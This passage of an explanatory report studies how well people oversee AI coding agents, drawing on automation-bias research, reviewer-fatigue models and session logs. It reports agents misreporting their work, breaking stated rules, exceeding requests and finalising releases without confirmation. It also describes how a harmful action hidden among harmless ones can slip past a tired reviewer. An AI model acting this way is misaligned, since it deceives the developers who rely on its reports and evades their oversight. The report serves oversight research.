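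Time is likely to be a bigger problem in a live session than in these experiments. Participants who caught a silent defect in one short function spent nearly 11 minutes on the task. An agent can write several such functions in that time, so a colleague who reads along will fall behind unless someone pauses the agent. Live watching seems better suited to mistakes a person can recognise quickly, such as the wrong website, an unjustified assumption or an appointment booked before opening time. To catch subtle errors in code, the team would do better to stop the agent at an agreed point and review the code then.

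All four experiments tested people supervising or checking alone. A second person would bring different knowledge, which should help most with thinking of a test that could fail, the step where the Python participants struggled most. The support worker thought of such a test for the clinic because they knew when it opened. A second person adds very little if both people rerun the agent's own test. Before anyone approves the work, a team could ask each observer to name one case the agent hasn't tried, and then run those cases.

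## Limits of attention, and whether more reviewers help

Research on aircraft and industrial plants is a better guide to how much a second reviewer helps than the experiments with AI agents are. Psychologists have studied for decades why people supervise reliable machines badly, and a few have compared one supervisor with two.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that having a computer run a plant while a person stands by in case of trouble can add to the operator's problems. Designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but leave them the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Her short paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

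According to a blog post by Voss, Norman Mackworth had observers in 1948 watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped twice its usual distance. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed, but somebody must then notice when the alarm fails, and an operator who has long seen it work probably won't. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

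If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge thought the operator's monitoring task was impossible if designers had installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough.

Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without practice and an operator who hasn't been running the process lacks an up-to-date picture of it. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A colleague who opens a shared session because something has just gone wrong doesn't have time to do that.

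Not all of this applies to agents. An agent produces a constant stream of text, so reading its trace is nothing like watching Mackworth's clock. Answering a hundred permission prompts, nearly all of them harmless, comes closer. The problem of speed applies fully. Bainbridge proposed that a computer whose decisions people must check should work by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient. She also observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Both points are further reasons to pause the agent for review.

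### Relying on a monitoring aid

Psychologists call it *complacency* when people check a reliable machine too little, and *automation bias* when they use its advice instead of looking for themselves. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't announce it, from *commission errors*, in which a person follows the machine's advice although better information contradicts it.

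Skitka had 80 students complete eight simulated flights each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and gauges, and pressed a button when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. These students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

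| Average per person | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid didn't announce | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | No instructions given | 3.92 |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The aid improved the overall score, but it was right on 88 of the 100 events and the students who had it scored almost exactly that, so their own watching added very little. Only one of these students followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

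Blind trust doesn't explain these errors, because on average the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

An automated check on an agent's actions may have a similar effect. It stops most dangerous actions, and people who know it is there may look less carefully for the ones it misses. But the students were working for course credit on a task with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect could be quite different for a developer whose own database is at risk.

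### Crews of two

Skitka's second experiment tested whether a partner helps. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. This resembles the driver-and-observers arrangement that some teams use for agent sessions, when the observer has other work to do.

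The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals on either measure, and *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), the journal version, reports the same result.

The study is unlikely to have found no difference just because it was too small. A rate of 1.85 misses out of six is about 31%. If the two members of a pair had watched independently, both would have missed an event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews on each side, an improvement that large would very probably have been visible. A smaller benefit could have gone undetected, and co-pilots without the multiplication problems might have done better.

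The experiment tested two other remedies. Showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect. Telling people about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 but didn't reduce omission errors. It seems easier to teach people to question advice than to get them to look for problems that nobody has announced.

### When each person checks less

Sharing a task can make each person work less hard at it, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

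In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people perform three tasks modelled on the control room of a chemical plant. One task was to monitor and cross-check an automated process that seldom failed, either with sole responsibility or with a partner. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) used a similar set-up in two experiments and also tested whether feedback on each person's own performance would counter social loafing. Its subtitle gives the main result: "Four Eyes Don't See More Than Two, if Everyone Turns a Blind Eye."

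Feeling responsible may protect against this. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Still, the result suggests that naming someone as a reviewer may not be enough to make that person check.

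The presence of other people can also improve performance. Skitka describes a 1920 experiment in which 93% of participants thought of more word associations with others present than alone. The psychologist Robert Zajonc later proposed that an audience strengthens whatever a person is already inclined to do, which helps with practised tasks and can hurt with unfamiliar or complex ones. Reviewing code that an agent has just written is usually unfamiliar and complex, so by this theory an audience could make reviewers worse at it.

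What crew members say to each other also seems to matter. In *Human Error and Group Work*, a lecture on how flight crews cooperate, Johnson reports that captains of crews that made fewer errors put more of their plans into words and asked for more information. Good captains may simply talk more, so this doesn't prove that talking prevents errors. But it takes a driver little effort to tell the observers what the agent is about to do and what would look wrong.

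### What several reviewers would catch

Anthropic's testers each refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while its automated check blocked 89%. Suppose a team puts several such people on one session and any of them can stop a command. If each independently refuses a share p, the chance that at least one of n reviewers refuses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For two reviewers this is 1 − 0.864², or 25.4%. Fifteen reviewers would stop 88.8%, slightly less than the check does, and sixteen would stop more than the check.

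More reviewers also stop more harmless actions. In Yan's experiment with everyday tasks, people who decided on every action refused about 6% of the necessary ones. The table applies the same formula to both rates, but they come from different studies, so the combination is only an illustration.

| Independent reviewers | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 6.0% |
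| 2 | 25.4% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 16.9% |
| 16 | 90.4% | 62.8% |

Sixteen reviewers who could each stop the agent would therefore stop nearly two thirds of its useful work.

Real reviewers usually do worse than this because they tend to miss the same dangerous commands. Suppose every reviewer caught the same 13.6% of dangerous commands and missed the rest. Then 16 reviewers would stop only as many as one.

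Suppose a careful 13.6% of people refused every dangerous command and everyone else refused none. Two reviewers picked at random would stop 25.4% of dangerous commands on average, but a team that knew who the careful people were could stop every dangerous command with just one of them.

For two reviewers with the same catch rate, a single number can describe the overlap. The correlation ρ is 0 when one person's success is unrelated to the other's and 1 when they always catch and miss the same commands:

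P(at least one catches) = 1 − (1 − p)² − ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two reviewers each have a 13.6% chance of catching a problem, the pair has a 25.4% chance when their catches are uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.3 reduces this to 21.8%, and a correlation of 1 reduces it to 13.6%, the same as for one reviewer.

Anything reviewers share can lead them to miss the same errors. They may read the same shortened trace or accept the same plausible explanation from the agent. Backup systems can also fail together from a single cause. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner exploded, and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems, which were supposed to back one another up. In a shared session, the first person to say "looks fine" may similarly bias everyone else's judgment.

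Loafing lowers each reviewer's own catch rate. If having a partner cut that rate from 13.6% to about 7%, the pair would stop no more commands than one reviewer working alone.

### Reviewers who know different things

A team can beat the independent formula if its members are good at catching different mistakes. Suppose half of an agent's mistakes concern the database and half concern how the clinic works. A database administrator catches only database mistakes, and 40% of those. A support worker catches only clinic mistakes, and also 40% of those. Each catches 20% of all mistakes. Together they catch 40%, while the independent formula gives 36%.

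| Team | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|
| One specialist | 20% |
| Two database administrators | 32% |
| Two people at 20% each, by the independent formula | 36% |
| One administrator and one support worker | 40% |

The two administrators do worse than the formula predicts because neither ever catches a clinic mistake, while the mixed pair does better because its members never catch the same mistake.

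If a mistake counts as caught when either person would catch it alone, a pair's catch rate can't exceed the sum of their separate rates, which is 27.2% at 13.6% each. Even if no two people caught the same mistake, it would take seven of them to exceed the automated check's catch rate. A team with low catch rates therefore gains more from helping one person review properly than from adding viewers.

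People who talk to each other can sometimes exceed this limit, because some mistakes take two people to recognise. In the clinic's migration, the support worker saw an odd appointment time and the administrator found out why it was odd. The formula leaves out these catches because it counts only mistakes that somebody would have spotted alone. Skitka's pairs had little chance of making such a catch, because both members had the same training and gauges and either could have spotted every error alone.

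### A model of a tiring reviewer

More people can also share the load. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when a reviewer receives too many requests. In this model a *guard*, a program that scores each action for risk, either allows the action or refers it to a person. The person judges perfectly up to some number of requests, the capacity C. After that, the person's reliability r falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%:

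r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the person has received so far. With a capacity of 25, the person catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The share they catch then falls to half by the 50th request and to one in five from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be hard to judge. By Turan's own labels, 83 needed a person's approval or should never run. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, scored the rest. Turan then varied how readily the guard referred actions and counted the dangerous ones that got through.

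| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that refers too few actions to the reviewer lets dangerous ones through itself, but one that refers too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions. The best setting is somewhere in between.

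Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that no people took part. Other features of the model also limit how well the result applies to real sessions. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, whereas most of what a coding agent does is harmless. The guard also performed poorly, and could catch every dangerous action only by referring almost everything.

Turan's guard can't refuse an action by itself, either. Claude Code's automated check can, which uses none of the reviewer's attention.

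The model is more useful for showing how accurate a guard has to be. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions and only the last is dangerous. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who receives all 200 has a 20% chance of catching it. If the guard refers only 20 actions, the reviewer stays within capacity and is certain to catch the dangerous one if it is among them. So the selective guard does better as long as it refers the dangerous action more than 20% of the time.

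An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer by hiding a harmful action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the guard referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, such an attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard referred 26%, no attack succeeded until the attacker had added about 100.

### Taking turns or watching together

Turan models one reviewer, but the same curve can be used to compare two ways of adding a second. Suppose a session produces 100 permission prompts, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them. The two reviewers can take 50 prompts each, or both can read all 100 and either can refuse.

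The answer depends on how good a fresh reviewer is. Turan assumes a perfect one and acknowledges that this is optimistic. The right-hand column instead uses a catch rate of 17% for a person's first 50 prompts and 5% after that, which simplifies the decline among Anthropic's testers.

| Arrangement | Turan's reviewer, with a capacity of 25 | Reviewer like Anthropic's testers |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads all 100 | 56% | 11% |
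| Two people read 50 each | 87% | 17% |
| Two people read all 100 independently | 69% | 20% |

With Turan's reviewer, taking turns is clearly better, because a second opinion adds nothing while the first person is still perfect. With reviewers like the testers, watching together is slightly better, but a correlation of about 0.36 between their catches would erase that advantage. Watching together also takes twice as many hours. For routine prompts, taking turns therefore looks like the better use of two people with the same skills. Watching together makes more sense for a few important decisions, and for people who would notice different things.

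This calculation leaves out a problem with handovers. As Bainbridge pointed out, someone who has just arrived doesn't know what has been happening. A short overlap between shifts would help.

### Whether supervising agents wears people down

Turan's reviewer presumably recovers overnight. Mitchell and colleagues describe a slower decline, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument goes roughly like this:

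1. Supervising an agent takes attention, knowledge of the task and the habit of questioning what one reads.
2. People keep these abilities by doing the work themselves, and using agents leaves them less of it to do.
3. As agents improve, people step in less often, so they are least prepared when a rare failure needs them.
4. If developers train agents on people's approvals, tired approvals may teach the agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to wave through.

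The second and third steps apply Bainbridge's reasoning to agents. The paper's evidence that AI use erodes skills comes largely from research on chatbots and other automation and from users' own accounts, so it gives little indication of how quickly someone who supervises agents would lose skills. The fourth step is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a potential feedback loop.

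They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as a plan unfolds, and that agents are changing too fast for adaptation alone to keep up. The tasks do differ, but people could still learn where agents tend to fail. In the Python experiment described earlier, participants caught more silent defects after seeing their first results, so feedback may speed up that learning.

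The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they note that reading an explanation also takes attention, which is already short, and that a wrong explanation can mislead. The earlier tests with Magentic-UI support their view, since the improved display made people more confident without helping them find more wrong answers.

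The third objection is that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has yet demonstrated such agents, and that training on people's preferences can't guarantee alignment if people prefer answers that make them less watchful.

A more practical reply is that software can take over part of the job, as Anthropic's check does for clearly dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgment. The disagreement is then about how much judgment is left to people, and whether they will still be good at it.

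Several of their remedies suit a team. They recommend breaks, shifts for long or high-stakes tasks, and regular practice without AI. They also recommend *role separation*, meaning that the person overseeing the agent shouldn't benefit from its work being approved. A driver who wants to finish by five o'clock benefits from approving, so an observer with no deadline may be a better judge.

Another proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's output and measure what share of them reviewers catch. Hardly any team knows its catch rate. But Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer whose failure rate was artificially raised to keep them alert. Teams might avoid that problem by planting only a few errors, agreeing to them in advance, and removing them before they can do harm.

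In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea to training, procedures and design. They argue that these usual ways of helping operators can also make a problem worse. For example, a rule that two people must approve every action could leave both of them more tired and less careful.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, such as some used in hiring. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a report on a seminar of specialists from several fields, outlines Articles 14 and 26. Oversight must happen while the system is in use and aim to reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The overseer must be able to step in, for example by stopping the system or overriding its output.

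The developer decides which oversight measures are appropriate and builds them in or specifies them for the organisation using the system. That organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. Skitka's results suggest that this awareness reduces commission errors but has little effect on omission errors.

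The seminar's participants also said that effective overseers need access to the relevant information, the power to change what happens, self-control and the right intentions. They added that a team can divide the work. In a shared session, a read-only observer may have the information and the driver may have the power to intervene.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd from a distance. The organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it considers the rule disproportionate.

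These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, including remote biometric identification, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The clinic's reminder software probably wouldn't be high-risk in either category.

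The two-person rule's requirement that people check separately is still worth borrowing. When an agent is about to change a live database, each reviewer could look at the evidence and write "yes" or "no" before hearing what the others think. A single "no" would hold the change until the team had discussed it.

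## What records of real sessions show

Records of ordinary sessions show what people do with their own work when nobody is testing them. Unlike experiments with planted mistakes, these records don't come with a known number of mistakes to find. The companies that make agents hold the largest sets of records. Some developers also publish their sessions, which lets outside researchers study them.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

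In February 2026, Anthropic reported how people supervise Claude Code, using sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Among users who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used *full auto-approval*, which lets the agent act without asking permission, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. These sessions took place before Anthropic introduced auto mode, so no second model checked the agent's actions.

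Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. The share of sessions with an interruption is higher than the share of turns. If each turn had the same independent chance of being interrupted, a ten-turn session would have a 40% chance of at least one interruption at the lower rate and a 61% chance at the higher rate.

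Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene.

That is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in auto-approval may just be people changing a setting. Users with 750 sessions also probably differ from most users. They had to average about five sessions a day to reach that number between late September and mid-February, and people that keen may have been readier to auto-approve from the start.

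Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. The most common reasons were:

| Why people interrupted the agent | Share | Why the agent stopped by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
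| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague request | 13% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

If the same split held for experienced users, they interrupted to add context or correct something in about 3% of turns. Not all of these interruptions were caused by agent mistakes, since the user may have forgotten to mention the context earlier.

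Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Both became more common as tasks grew more complex, but Claude's questions increased faster. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, they were more than twice as common as interruptions on the most complex tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. Questions are still useful in a shared session, because observers can catch up while the agent waits for an answer.

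In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' own agents, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take about four that nobody could undo. Some kind of human involvement was visible in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

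### Approved prompts and rejected plans

By August, Anthropic had found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, according to its announcement that auto mode would become the default.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands without looking. The rate alone doesn't show this, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action refused about 6% of the necessary ones. Claude Code users refused only 3% of all commands, so their refusals could in principle all have been of harmless commands, or all of dangerous ones. Anthropic's test with planted commands is much better evidence of inattention, because the right answer was known.

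The 97% approval rate also covers only the prompts that people still see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that allows shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic found that 5% of these rules allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed something nearly equivalent, such as any Python command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. People who have turned off the prompts they found tiresome drop out of the approval rate, so those who remain may well be the more patient reviewers.

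A plan is easier to reject than a command because it arrives once, at a pause, and describes an approach the user probably has an opinion about. A developer who sees forty prompts to approve commands in an afternoon may have no opinion on any of them. Users may also reject a plan that isn't wrong because they want to add a detail.

*SWE-chat* found a similar pattern in logs that developers made public. Of the turns that users interrupted, 14.7% ended just after the agent finished its plan, although that step made up only about 0.1% of all tool calls. The logging software may record some rejected plans as interruptions, in which case the two findings partly reflect the same behaviour.

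If people already object most readily at the planning stage, that is a sensible time to invite colleagues. However, an agent can still carry out a sound plan badly, as happened in the clinic's first session.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model then gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how serious the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

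Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This looks like a trial of the two methods, but it isn't a fair one. The first problem is the flagging. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, and the percentages depend on that number. The following figures are invented to show how:

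| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 60 | 60 |
| Sessions flagged for review, including those 60 | 950 | 2,500 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

In this example, the two modes are equally dangerous but still produce exactly the published percentages. This could happen if the safety systems flagged sessions in which the automated check had blocked something, even though the block had prevented the harm. The systems might instead flag manual-approval sessions too often, and then the real gap would be larger than the published one.

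Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand would have used manual mode for work on live databases, where a single mistake is more likely to reach severity 7. On the other hand, people who chose auto mode may have run longer sessions, with more chances for something to go wrong.

The announcement doesn't mention any comparison between the grading model's scores and human ones. If the grading model shared the automated check's tendency to infer consent that users hadn't given, it would score some harmful actions as requested and leave them out of the 2.4%.

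Finally, the accounts that agreed to share data may not be typical. "Manual" also doesn't mean that a person read every command, because many users had rules that let commands run without asking for approval. It is therefore unclear how often anyone saw the harmful action before it ran in the harmful manual sessions.

Anthropic could compare the modes fairly by assigning sessions to them at random and having people grade a random sample from each without knowing the mode. The flagged sessions add to the tester study because they involved real harm rather than planted commands, but they are weak evidence about how much safer auto mode is.

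### Objections between turns

SWE-chat lets outsiders see the same behaviour. Stanford researchers collect its sessions from developers who installed Entire.io, a tool that logs agent sessions, and who store the logs with their public code. The first release, in April 2026, had about 6,000 sessions. By September the dataset had almost 18,000 from 589 users, and about 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code.

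For the Claude Code sessions, the researchers counted three things as a share of turns:

| What happened | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped to ask for clarification | about 3% |
| The user interrupted the agent | 4.5% |
| The user pushed back once the agent had finished | 45.7% |

They divided pushback into three types. In a *correction*, the user redirects the agent or supplies something it lacked, for example by telling it it changed the wrong file. In a *rejection*, the user refuses or reverses the work without saying what to do instead. In a *failure report*, the user says the result doesn't work. In one recorded example, the agent announced a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken.

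Users pushed back after a turn about ten times as often as they interrupted one, so supervision in these logs is mostly quick review between turns, with little live steering. This makes sense because the median turn lasts about 20 seconds, which leaves hardly any time to read what the agent is doing.

Unlike in Anthropic's data, people in SWE-chat interrupted the agent more often than it stopped to ask a question. The SWE-chat paper calls the low rate of questions surprising. The two studies may be counting different things, since SWE-chat appears to count uses of a particular question tool, while Anthropic's count includes stops to request passwords or test results. The users also differ. SWE-chat covers early adopters of a new tool working on public code, and about 16% of its sessions come from Entire.io's own project.

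The 46% also has a wide margin of error. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, classified each message as pushback or not, and its pushback labels matched human labels on 79 of 100 messages. If it is wrong 21% of the time across all the messages, the true share could be anywhere from 25% to 67%, depending on how far its errors cancel out.

Pushback varied considerably with the topic of the work. It reached 74% for work on user interfaces, where the user can often see mistakes at a glance, such as a misplaced button. Agents may also be worse at interfaces. But if people mostly object to what they can see, a low rate of pushback on, say, database code would be weak evidence that the code is good.

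### What developers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger analysis that looks at the content of the objections. It covers 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, of which 14,789 came from public files that developers had exported with SpecStory and 5,785 from the first release of SWE-chat. The two studies can't fully confirm each other because they share the SWE-chat sessions, which make up more than a quarter of the larger study's data.

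The researchers had GPT-5.4 read each session and pick out *episodes* in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass checked each episode against quotations from the session and discarded almost half, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. An episode could take more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

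| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | Built endless scrolling instead of separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | Said a deployment had succeeded when it hadn't |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Broke the build or caused tests to fail |
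| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | Blamed stored temporary files for a fault in one source file |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | Took a question as permission to change the code |
| Ran a command wrongly | 3% | Ran its checks against the wrong target |

A colleague who knows what the developer asked for can notice a broken rule without being able to read the code, which is a reason to let observers see the session from the beginning. Because agents sometimes misreport their work, colleagues who read only the agent's messages in a chat channel will sometimes read a false account.

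The model attributed the problem to a vague or incomplete request from the developer in 15% of episodes, and it couldn't determine the cause from the conversation in 27%.

The two studies also report very different rates. In sessions run from the command line, Tang and colleagues found about one episode for every 20 user messages. SWE-chat, whose sessions also come mainly from command-line agents, found pushback in nearly one turn in two, about nine times as often. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, and a rate of "pushback" means little without one. SWE-chat counts a change of requirements as a correction and counts each message separately. Tang and colleagues treat several complaints about one problem as one episode and drop the doubtful cases.

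Episodes per message fell over the period, but broken rules and misreported work made up a growing share of them, while faulty code and wrong diagnoses became less common. If that continues, reviewers will increasingly need to check whether the agent followed its instructions and reported its work accurately, as well as whether the code works.

### Who noticed, and what happened next

In 90.5% of the episodes, the mistake only wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust. In 8.4%, it damaged the code or another system in a way that was easy to reverse. The damage was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes, in which agents, for example, finalised a software release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

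Tang and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as evidence that agents are safe. The developers were checking the work as they went, which may have stopped small mistakes from growing. Sessions run from the command line, where developers tend to delegate larger jobs, had a higher share of damage to shared projects and outside services than sessions in a code editor.

The conversation shows a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes, or 1,504 of them:

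| How the episode ended | Share of the 1,504 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fixed it after the developer objected | 91.5% | 1,376 |
| The developer took over | 5.5% | 83 |
| The agent corrected itself | 3.0% | 45 |

The study can't show how often agents correct their own mistakes, because it counts an episode only if the developer objected. When an agent runs a failing test, sees the error and fixes its code before anyone comments, the researchers record nothing. The same rule explains why the developer is the one who notices the problem in practically every episode. The 91.5% covers only the few episodes in which the conversation shows a resolution, so it doesn't mean that complaining usually led to a fix.

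Agents corrected themselves more often when their tools reported the problem. They did so in about a fifth of the resolved episodes that involved badly run commands, presumably because the error message appeared immediately. A mistake such as subtracting an hour from a winter reminder produces no error message.

The other 90.7% of episodes have no visible ending. The developer may have been satisfied and moved on, fixed the code by hand, or given up. A small user study suggests that some developers do give up. For *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built software that imitates a particular user, based on one of that person's recorded sessions. The simulated user then steered three different agents through part of the same work. Sixteen people read the results for their own sessions and judged whether each of the simulated user's replies sounded like them.

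Three of the sixteen participants said their simulated selves kept insisting on things they would have let go. One simulated user kept asking for a live test after the agent had explained that it had no network access. The simulation otherwise did fairly well. Participants marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them and another 38% as partly like them.

This evidence is thin, since it comes from a handful of comments on replays of at most three replies each. But it weakens the assumption, which most analysis of logs depends on, that a user who stops objecting has accepted the result. Kim and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their own method. They also note that their simulated user reads every tool call, while a real user may only skim them. Real users therefore probably object less often than the simulated one, both because they see less and because they tire of arguing.

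Many sessions may contain few objections. A model searched the sessions of 16 participants for a message in which the participant pushed back, and found a usable one for only 6. It considered only messages followed by at least three more exchanges, so it would have missed an objection near the end of a session.

### Why no catch rate follows

A catch rate needs two numbers:

catch rate = mistakes caught / (mistakes caught + mistakes missed)

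Logs are an uncertain record of the mistakes developers catch. An interruption can mean that a developer caught a mistake, changed their mind, or ran out of patience. Some catches never reach the log, as when a developer corrects a line in the editor without telling the agent.

Session logs don't show how many mistakes the agent made in total, because a mistake that nobody notices looks the same in the log as correct work. Suppose a developer interrupts 9 turns in 100, and 3 of those interruptions correct a real mistake. The log would contain the same three corrections whether the agent made 3 mistakes and the developer caught them all, or it made 30 and the developer caught 10%.

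For the same reason, a change in the interruption rate is hard to interpret. The average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Staff may have been watching less closely, but Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which makes it more likely that they had less to correct. Even this is not certain, because Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

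To estimate the missed mistakes, researchers need evidence from outside the conversation. For example, SWE-chat ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security weaknesses, on the code before and after each *commit* (a saved set of changes to the project).

| Who wrote the committed code | New weaknesses per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| The developer alone | 0.12 |
| The developer and the agent together | 0.15 |
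| The agent, at least 99% of it | 0.47 |

These weaknesses were still in the code when the developer committed it. Developers pushed back on about 46% of turns in all three groups, yet when the agent wrote nearly all the code, almost four times as many weaknesses per line got through as when developers wrote it themselves. How often developers object therefore seems a poor guide to how many weaknesses they miss.

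The comparison has its own problems. One rule, about how a project refers to outside build tools, accounts for a third of the findings, and the agent may have worked on different kinds of code. Semgrep also looks only for patterns it knows, so it would have found nothing wrong with the clinic's reminders.

A team could build a similar record from its own work. When a bug turns up, someone can trace it to the session that introduced it and check whether the faulty line was on screen and who was watching. Over a few months this would give a rough count of missed mistakes, though only those that someone eventually found.

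None of these studies separates sessions with several people from sessions with one, so they offer no evidence on whether a second person helps. Even a shared session's log may omit the second person's part. In the clinic's migration, the log would show that the developer refused a request and told the agent to leave the online bookings alone. It would not show that the support worker noticed the problem, because the support worker spoke on a video call. Unless the developer adds a note on who spotted the error, anyone who studies the log later will count it as caught by one person working alone.

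## Interviews and fieldwork with people who use agents

Logs seldom show why a developer refused a request or who else was watching. Researchers have therefore asked developers about their habits, and two researchers have observed a laboratory that tests agents.

### Developers who rarely watched

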